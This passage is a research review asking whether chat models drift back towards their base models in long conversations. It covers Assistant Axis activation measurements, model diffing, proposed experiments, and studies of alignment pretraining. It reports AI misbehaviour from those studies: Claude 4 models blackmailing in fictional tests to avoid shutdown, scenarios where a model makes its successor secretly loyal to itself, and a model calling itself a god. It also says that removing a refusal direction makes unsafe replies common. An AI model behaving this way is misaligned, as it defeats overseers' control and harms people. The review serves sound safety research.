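With an open model, an experimenter can also examine the internal activations that produce the output probabilities. Researchers have tracked these activations through conversations with three chat models to measure how far each model moved from its usual assistant character. This measurement doesn't show how close each model came to its base model.

### Activations and directions

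A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, every layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers, called an **activation**, which carries information about that token and the text before it. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Many properties of a text, such as how polite it is, correspond roughly to directions in this space.

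The **projection** of an activation on a direction measures how far the activation lies along that direction. In two dimensions, an activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (−2, 4) also has a projection of 2, although the two points are far apart, because a projection measures only one property of an activation.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. They find out what a direction does by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it generates text.

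### How the Assistant Axis is built

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues) looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from the other characters a chat model can play. It used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers started with 275 roles, including consultant, jester, ghost and hive, and five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model classified each answer as fully in role, partly in role or not in role, and the researchers discarded the last group. They averaged the middle-layer activations separately over the fully and partly in-role answers. Each average was one point, so a role could have two. For the default assistant's point, they averaged the activations over another 1,200 answers,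 given with a neutral system prompt or none.

The **Assistant Axis** runs from the average of the fully played roles to the default assistant, so a high projection means the model is behaving much as it usually does. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from bards and ghosts at one end to reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the reviewers and consultants. This direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models.

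Steering the models along the axis changed their behaviour. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the assistant made all three models less likely to give harmful answers when a prompt told them to play a harmful character.

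The axis covers only a small part of what happens inside a model. Together, all the dimensions along which the roles varied accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations over ordinary chat replies, so a chat model could change a great deal without moving along the axis.

### What moved the models along it

Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations about coding, writing, the philosophy of AI, and emotional problems of the kind people take to a therapist. They wrote five user profiles for each subject, and a model generated 20 topics for each profile, which gave 100 conversations per subject, each up to 15 turns long. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took turns as the user, and the researchers averaged the chat model's projection at each turn.

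In coding and writing conversations, the models mostly stayed near the assistant end, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users wanted a particular creative voice. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three models drifted away from the assistant end, whichever model played the user. Real users might cause less drift, because the simulated user had instructions to evoke "interesting persona behavior".

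To find the cause, the researchers converted each user message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and tested how well these numbers predicted the next reply's projection onto the axis. They measured this with R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. The latest message predicted the projection itself well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but predicted its change from the previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

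The first figure fits adaptation to content better than a steady effect of length. If each turn moved the model a fixed distance, its position would depend on the number of turns, and the content of the latest message would be a poor predictor of it. The second figure is less informative here, because under a steady effect every change would be the same size and messages could not predict differences between changes. It does count against a gradual accumulation, in which each message pushes the model some distance from its previous position, because messages should then predict changes better than positions.

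A low R² for changes is also what one would expect if only the latest message mattered. Let *E* be the R² for position and ρ the correlation between the effects of successive messages. If the remaining variation is independent from turn to turn, the R² for the change is roughly

*E*(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − *E*ρ)].

With *E* at 0.65 and ρ at 0.55, this comes to 0.10. Successive messages in a conversation are usually about the same topic, so a correlation of this size is plausible.

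However, the regression seems to have pooled all four subjects, so part of the high R² may come from differences between subjects, such as between a coding question and a confession. The messages also depend on the conversation so far, as the researchers point out, and late messages may differ recognisably from early ones. A better analysis would take each subject separately, predict the position from both the message and the turn number, and check whether the turn number improves the prediction.

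In one case study, a user told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and Qwen's projection dropped. When the user later asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, the projection rose back into the assistant's range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. The context had grown longer by then, so length can't explain the recovery.

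None of this rules out a slower effect in much longer conversations. The simulated users were told to keep most messages to two sentences, so a 15-turn conversation probably came to less than 10,000 tokens. That is shorter than the 16,384-token sequences in the main fine-tuning round of Apertus 1.5. An effect that lowered the projection by 1% for every 1,000 tokens would lower it by 5% after 5,000 tokens, which differences between subjects could easily hide, but by 50% after 50,000. *Persistent Personas?* used dialogues of more than 100 rounds but measured only the models' answers.

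### Why another character is not the base model

Even a large drop along the Assistant Axis would not show that a chat model had moved back towards its base model. Both ends of the axis come from the chat model, one from its default behaviour and the other from the characters it plays on request. A chat model that plays a ghost has moved far from the assistant, but it is following an instruction, as post-training taught it to do.

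The base model has much the same arrangement of characters. Lu and colleagues ran the chat version's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis on its activations. The three main directions along which the characters differed had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding directions in the chat model. The default assistant was again at one end of the first direction. Some of this similarity must come from both models processing the same text.

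The researchers also report that, for each role, the base and chat versions' points had a cosine similarity above 0.99. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because activations in one layer often share a large component. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 even though their second numbers have opposite signs.

A chat model could revert completely to its base model and hardly move along the axis if the base model also represents an assistant's answers at the assistant end and the transcript still reads like an assistant's. The chat model could also move away from the assistant end without getting any closer to its base model.

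To see what the axis represents before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times for each opening at each steering strength. With steering towards the assistant, more of the speakers in the completions were therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals, and fewer had a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters from pretraining, with the idea of being an AI added later.

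Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found the same kind of inheritance in Olmo 3 7B. They extracted directions for four traits, including evil and sycophancy, from checkpoints saved during pretraining. They described a character who had the trait or its opposite, let the base model continue the story, and compared the activations. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. Results for Apertus 8B were broadly similar. Post-training had mostly changed how strongly the model expressed these traits, so finding such a direction active late in a conversation would not show whether the behaviour came from the base model or the chat model.

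### A direction from the base model to the chat model

A more direct test would replace the Assistant Axis with a direction from the base model to the chat model. No published study seems to have tried this on long conversations.

1. Give both models the same collection of short conversations in the same format. At each token, subtract the base model's middle-layer activation from the chat model's. The average of these differences is the direction *d*.
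2. Choose a fixed set of replies to a probe question, and have both models read them after a short context and after a long one.
3. At each token of the replies, compute the score *r* = (*h*_chat − *h*_base) · *d* / |*d*|², where *h*_chat and *h*_base are the two models' activations and |*d*| is the length of *d*.
4. Record how far each model's own activations moved along *d* between the short and long contexts, and how far the chat model moved along the Assistant Axis.

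The average score is exactly 1 on the conversations used to compute *d*, and it would be 0 if the models' activations became identical. As with output divergence, a change in the score may come from the base model, so the fourth step is necessary. The table shows the results that different causes would produce.

| What happens in the long context | Score *r* | Total distance between the two activations | Chat model's own movement along *d* | Projection on the Assistant Axis |
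|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model reverts | Falls | Falls | Towards the base model | May barely change |
| The base model adapts to the transcript | Falls | Falls | Little | Little change |
| The chat model takes on another character | Little change | Little change | Little | Falls |
| The difference between the models changes direction | Falls | Stays the same | Varies | Varies |

The case in the last row is easy to miss. If the difference between the two models kept its length but turned by 60 degrees, the score would fall by half even though the models were just as far apart as before. Distance alone isn't enough either, because it shows how far a model has moved but not in which direction. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, measures drift as the distance between two models' average activations on the same prompts.

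The first step has a precedent. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the differences over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. When the fine-tuning had been narrow, the average revealed what it was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the average translated into words such as "culinary", and steering with it produced recipes.

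Ordinary chat training left little or nothing readable in the average activation difference. This could be a problem for the proposed test too, because post-training may change activations differently in different situations, so that much of the change cancels out when averaged. Computing *d* on assistant replies instead of random web text should help. The experimenter should also check that *d* separates the two models on new conversations, and that steering the base model with it produces more assistant-like text. If *d* fails these checks, a flat score late in a conversation would not show whether the chat model had moved back towards its base model.

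Minder and colleagues also found that a final round of narrow training can account for most of the difference, even when the model is compared with the original base model. If a developer finished post-training with mathematics, *d* might therefore mostly represent mathematics.

### Controls for the direction

A score on *d* needs to be compared with scores on other directions, but random directions set too low a standard. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the projection of any change on a random direction is typically only 1/64 of the size of the change. Minder and colleagues also note that a random direction may have almost no effect on the rest of the model's computation. They instead used 64 directions, each the difference between the base model's activations at two random positions in chat text, because the model uses such directions. The same control would suit a test of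 reversion. If the chat model moves as far along many of these directions as along *d*, it has changed in general rather than towards its base model.

The experimenter should also check how similar *d* is to the Assistant Axis. If the two nearly coincide, a result on one can't be separated from a result on the other. But a low cosine similarity would not prove that they do different things. The earliest trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted had a similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet steered the finished model towards the same traits. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a method for estimating how a shift in one layer would change the model's final layer. An experimenter could use it to compare the effects of the two directions, as well as the angle between them.

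The comparison needs a separate control for length, because activations may also change with a token's position. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) compares checkpoints on inputs that repeat one token, to separate the effect of position from that of content. Such inputs would be a poor choice for this test, because long repetition triggers the attention fault that Yona and colleagues described. Several kinds of varied filler would be safer.

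A more serious problem is that a direction's meaning can change during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones, then tested it on replayed conversations. In one, a model comes to claim consciousness, and in another it describes the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. The direction still separated true from false answers to general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the subjects of the conversations, so that false answers lay on the "true" side.

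Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. The effect was similar when Gemma had written its own side of the consciousness conversation, but much weaker after a story that was clearly fiction. When the transcript was an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, which again fits adaptation to content. However, they tested only a few conversations, and a smaller, 4-billion-parameter Gemma model showed little change.

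An experimenter therefore can't assume that *d* or the Assistant Axis means the same thing after 50,000 tokens as it did at the start. They can test this by recomputing both from a separate set of long conversations and comparing them with the originals. If the new *d* points the same way but is shorter, the two models really have become more alike in this respect.

### Whether the two models share a space

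Subtracting one model's activations from another's makes sense only if the same direction represents roughly the same thing in both. This is plausible for a chat model and its base model, because the chat model starts as a copy of the base model, but post-training could have changed what the directions represent.

*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with **sparse autoencoders**. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. *Feature Drift* trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, allowing 100 features per activation, and then applied them to the chat versions.

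The base models' dictionaries still worked well on the chat models' activations. Switching from web text to conversations raised the share of variation they left unexplained by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 or 3. The two models' activations therefore seem comparable enough to subtract.

The two models used the features differently, however. On identical web text, their activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 at about 13% of tokens in the early and late layers and 17% in the middle ones. At those tokens, only 10% to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones.

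Other methods may exaggerate how much the models share. A **crosscoder**, for example, learns one dictionary for both models but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, researchers compare the lengths of the two directions. If they are about equal, the feature is shared, and if one is close to zero, the feature belongs to the other model. But *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error for both. The dictionaries in *Feature Drift* avoid this bias because they were trained on the base model alone. However, they can capture anything new in the chat model only as unexplained variation, which could matter a great deal for behaviour even if it is only a few percent of the total.

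Researchers also have to check that activations are comparable for each pair of models. In Gemma 3 1B, Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning had changed the activations so much that replacing them with the original model's along almost any direction disrupted the model. In *Feature Drift*, by contrast, dictionaries transferred within the Qwen2.5 pairs with almost no loss, probably because the base models had already seen many conversations. This similarity is also a problem, because the chat models may have little room to move back towards their base models.

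If post-training mainly changes when features become active, a test of reversion could track particular features instead of one average direction. For both the chat and base versions of Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests relative to harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into one direction and removed it from the chat model's activations, the share of safe replies to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Doing the same with the base model's features lowered it only to about 70%.

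These lists would allow a fairly specific test. The experimenter would give the chat model the same harmful requests early and late in long conversations and record which features responded. If the model were reverting, the features on its own list should respond less later on, and those on the base model's list should respond more. If the features on both lists stopped responding, the model would more likely have failed to detect the harm, which would suggest generic degradation.

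## What each result would mean for alignment pretraining

Probabilities, text and activations can all show whether a chat model moves back towards its base model. How much the move would matter depends on how the base model behaves, which developers can influence through the pretraining data. Several experiments in 2026 measured how much of this influence remains in the finished chat model, but none varied the context length.

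### Experiments that changed the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better texts in a late stage called midtraining. Their four main versions differed only in their text about AI. The first used the web text unchanged. The second left out most documents about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and act badly in one version and well in the other.

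They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action in the 2,671 scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. All four models received the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training.

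| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | Chat model, told it is an AI assistant | Chat model, told it is helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned AI added | 9% | 12% | 9% |

The documents about aligned AI had a large effect, which post-training weakened but did not remove. The effect also extended to the 1,503 scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%.

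More surprisingly, the misaligned AI version was the worst of the four base models but the second best of the chat models. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target in post-training if the model has already learned to represent it. Each version was trained only once, so the result may also be partly due to chance.

They also tested whether further training would return the chat models to the base model's behaviour. After another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the chat models' rates stayed close to their post-training levels. This counts against the "alignment elasticity" they had cited from earlier work, though both the result and that idea concern further training rather than conversations.

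In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a less encouraging follow-up. OpenAI took a pretrained model the size of its reasoning model o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, a second on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, with no safety training.

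On the original scenarios, the three copies still came out in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than those of the models in the first study. Overall, OpenAI found that the effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after reasoning training. In five of seven chat tests, the copy trained on aligned documents and the copy trained on misaligned documents scored about the same. In one of the other two, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better. In tests of agents at work, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few, and that the effects of documents added earlier might last longer.

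Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further and introduced the assistant's character during pretraining. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, with a special token before each comment to mark the assistant as the speaker. Another model wrote the comments by following a constitution, a document that sets out the values the assistant should hold. The largest models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. Every version received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations.

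On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the model with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the model without any, and 19 points less often than one that received the same comments only at the end. Late comments worked at least as well as comments throughout for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

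The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning conversations were in the same style as the comments. Minder and colleagues call this connection **persona binding**. They also removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The chat model still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model trained without the comments never did. So some of what the chat model said must have come directly from pretraining.

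### What follows from each explanation

Under **reversion**, the base model's dispositions would matter more as the context grew. If both chat models reverted completely, the one trained on misaligned documents would go from 27% back to 51%, while the one trained on unaltered text would go only from 41% to 45%. A developer who compared the two in short conversations would therefore choose the model that behaved worse in long ones.

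Reversion would also affect when to add the documents. Tice and colleagues trained another version that received documents about aligned AI only in a final billion tokens after midtraining. Its base model chose the misaligned action 1% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents were spread throughout. The corresponding chat models chose it 14% and 12% of the time. Adding the documents late would therefore look slightly worse in short conversations but clearly better if long conversations returned the chat model fully to its base model's behaviour.

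In these models, though, alignment pretraining is useful even without reversion. The documents about aligned AI already lower the chat model's rate by 29 points, and full reversion would increase that reduction only to 36 points. Reversion would matter more for models like OpenAI's, where the effect had mostly faded but might come back in a long conversation.

**Generic degradation** would mean that alignment pretraining has little special value in long conversations. A model that has lost track of its task may fail to recognise a harmful request, whatever its pretraining taught it about AI. Training on longer conversations should help more, and *TurnWise* (2026) offers some support for this. Adding multi-turn conversations to Olmo 3 7B's training improved the model's answers at every turn and slowed their decline over the conversation.

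If the cause is **adaptation** to content, pretraining matters because it teaches the model the characters that a conversation can bring out. A conversation that has turned into a story about a rogue AI draws on whatever the model has learned about such characters, and length matters only because it gives the story time to develop. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) showed that content can easily bring out a character. They midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only when a special token is present, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with that token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. But prompts that merely resembled the ones from fine-tuning brought back more of the bad behaviour.

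Developers would then want good examples of many kinds of AI character, including fictional ones. The evidence on fiction is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that stories about kind and virtuous AI systems helped much less than documents about the specific choices in their scenarios. But at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AI significantly reduced misconduct in tests that did not resemble the stories. Anthropic's models are more capable, which may have helped them apply a story's lesson elsewhere.

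**Convergence** on trained habits would point to post-training, where those habits come from. Pretraining can still influence which habits a model acquires, as Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They midtrained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the preferences themselves. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. If long conversations strengthen such habits, the two copies could become less alike without either returning to its base model.

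### Which of the base model's behaviours would return

A base model can behave in many ways, so reversion alone would not make alignment pretraining useful in long conversations. A chat model might revert to producing web text in general, for example by answering a question about train times with a travel blog. Or it might continue the conversation as a transcript in which one speaker is an AI system, and its behaviour would then depend on how the base model predicts an AI assistant behaves.

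Alignment pretraining mainly targets the second case. Tice and colleagues measured their base models with prompts that began by telling the model it was an artificial intelligence. A page about trains contains no such cue, so documents about AI are unlikely to change how the model continues it. The documents hardly changed even the model's scores on five broad personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness.

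The same is largely true of synthetic persona pretraining, even though its comments sit inside ordinary web pages. The comments always follow the assistant token, so a chat model that had gone back to writing plain web pages would be unlikely to produce them. Minder and colleagues tested the finished models without the token, replacing it in the chat template with the ordinary word "assistant". Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every version, while scores on values barely changed. A long conversation might likewise weaken refusals without affecting values, so a test should measure the two separately.

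Kutasov and colleagues describe something close to the second case. They studied why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they were acting as agents and faced being shut down. They think safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and didn't adequately cover agents, so the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

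The cause there was an unfamiliar kind of situation, not length. A conversation of 100,000 tokens might also be unfamiliar if safety training covered only short ones. But the evidence also fits adaptation, because the prompt reads like fiction and the model may have been playing a role in it. Kutasov and colleagues inferred the role of pretraining from the effects of changing it, and did not measure whether the chat model's probabilities had moved towards the base model's.

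An experimenter can tell the two kinds of return apart by using the base model to score each late reply twice, once after a neutral web page that doesn't mention AI and once after the transcript. A reply that fits better after the web page suggests a return to web text, while one that fits better after the transcript suggests a return to the base model's version of an assistant.

### An experiment with matched post-training

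The most decisive experiment would be to give the same long contexts to chat models with different pretraining but identical post-training, and test whether their behaviour diverges as the contexts grow. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. According to *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), most alignment tests still use a single turn.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether training on documents about principles for AI behaviour matters more in longer contexts. They trained Qwen models on such documents, fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations, and then tested them as email agents working with long contexts. Misconduct by Qwen2.5-32B fell from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning but without the documents. But they did not vary the length of the context, so their result can't answer that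 question.

Tice and colleagues released their models, which have a context window of 16,384 tokens. An experimenter could present the same scenarios after 500, 4,000 and 15,000 tokens of conversation about cooking or tax forms. The table gives the rates of choosing the misaligned action. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show what to expect if a long context moved each chat model halfway to its base model or halfway to random guessing.

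| Documents added | Base model | Chat model, short context | Halfway to the base model | Halfway to guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% | 43% | 46% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% | 39% | 38% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9% | 12% | 11% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 74% | 48% | 61% | 49% |
| Aligned AI, at the end | 1% | 14% | 8% | 32% |

An experimenter who tested only the model in the second row could not tell reversion from degradation, because its rate rises to nearly the same level in both cases. The models with aligned documents are much more useful, because reversion would make them safer as the context grew, while guessing would make them worse. A rate of 61% in the fourth row would also be hard to explain by degradation, since random guessing between two options can't raise the rate above 50%.

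The gap between the models with misaligned and aligned documents is a simple overall measure. For the pair with documents throughout pretraining, the gap is 14 points in a short context and would reach 42 after complete reversion, an increase of about 27 points before rounding. With 2,671 scenarios, sampling error alone makes a change in this gap uncertain by about 3 points either way, and differences between prompts and contexts add to that. An increase should therefore be at least about 5 points, nearly a fifth of complete reversion, to count as evidence of reversion. The increase should also grow with each increase in length and appear in the other pair. Agreement between pairs is especially important because each version comes from a single training run.

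The experiment needs several controls. The experimenter should measure the base models again, in the same format and after the same contexts as the chat models, because the published rates come from slightly different prompts. Two-choice questions with plain factual answers would show how much of any change is due to guessing. Length-matched filler and a second set of conversations about AI would each distinguish the effect of length from that of content. If the models diverge after a short conversation about rogue AI but not after a long one about tax forms, the cause is adaptation.

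To test for convergence, the models should read shared transcripts in one run and their own replies in another. Because these models share their post-training, convergence on common habits should usually narrow the gap between them.

Reversion could also narrow the gap between the two copies. In the cheese experiment, fine-tuning on the preferences increased the difference that the documents had created, so a return to the earlier state would reduce it. The experimenter has to know how far apart the base models are before deciding what would count as reversion.

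A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. The experimenter can check this by blending each chat model with its base model at a known weight, such as λ = 0.2, and giving the blends the same scenarios. If the blends widened the gap by 5 points, while the longest context changed it by between −2 and +2, that would rule out all but a slight return to the base model's idea of an AI assistant, at least up to 15,000 tokens.

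A null result would not rule out a return to general web text, because models trained on different documents about AI might behave alike after such a return. The experimenter would need to measure each model's divergence from its base model to check. Alignment pretraining would still be useful after a null result, because its 29-point advantage in short contexts does not depend on reversion.

### Small models and frontier models

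These models are small and lightly post-trained, so frontier models may behave differently. Some developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, but neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues used any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's result suggests that the influence of pretraining documents can fade during reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning alone matched their method on Qwen3-32B once it included enough examples of written reasoning, although misconduct was by then so rare that the test could hardly have shown a difference.

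Results may not carry over directly from one model size to another. O'Brien and colleagues got their main result with a 120-billion-parameter model but could not reliably reproduce it with 30-billion- and 550-billion-parameter models from the same family. Small models may also be poorly suited to testing long conversations. In tests of up to 60 turns, *PASK* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash improved over the first dozen turns, while GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 86.7 to 70.3. A drop that large could easily hide a modest reversion towards the base model.

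Some evidence points the other way. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model in the class of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, on documents about Claude's constitution, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's had no safety component, which may explain the different outcomes. In synthetic persona pretraining, the advantage of early comments over late ones on moral dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 in the larger one, but the comparison covers only two sizes, and the larger model also had five times as much pretraining data.

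Both findings address only part of the objection. They suggest that the effects of pretraining can survive in larger models and under heavier training, but they don't show that a long context would bring back effects that had faded.

Reversion should be easier to find in lightly post-trained models, because there is less post-training to undo. If even these small models showed none, reversion in heavily post-trained models would seem less likely, at least at similar context lengths. A positive result would be harder to extend to frontier models. Either way, contexts of a million tokens would remain untested.

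The companies could settle much of this themselves, without training new models, by repeating their existing alignment tests after long contexts. OpenAI already has three matched models the size of o4-mini. Kutasov and colleagues have two Haiku-class models that differ only in whether they were trained on the constitutional documents before the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
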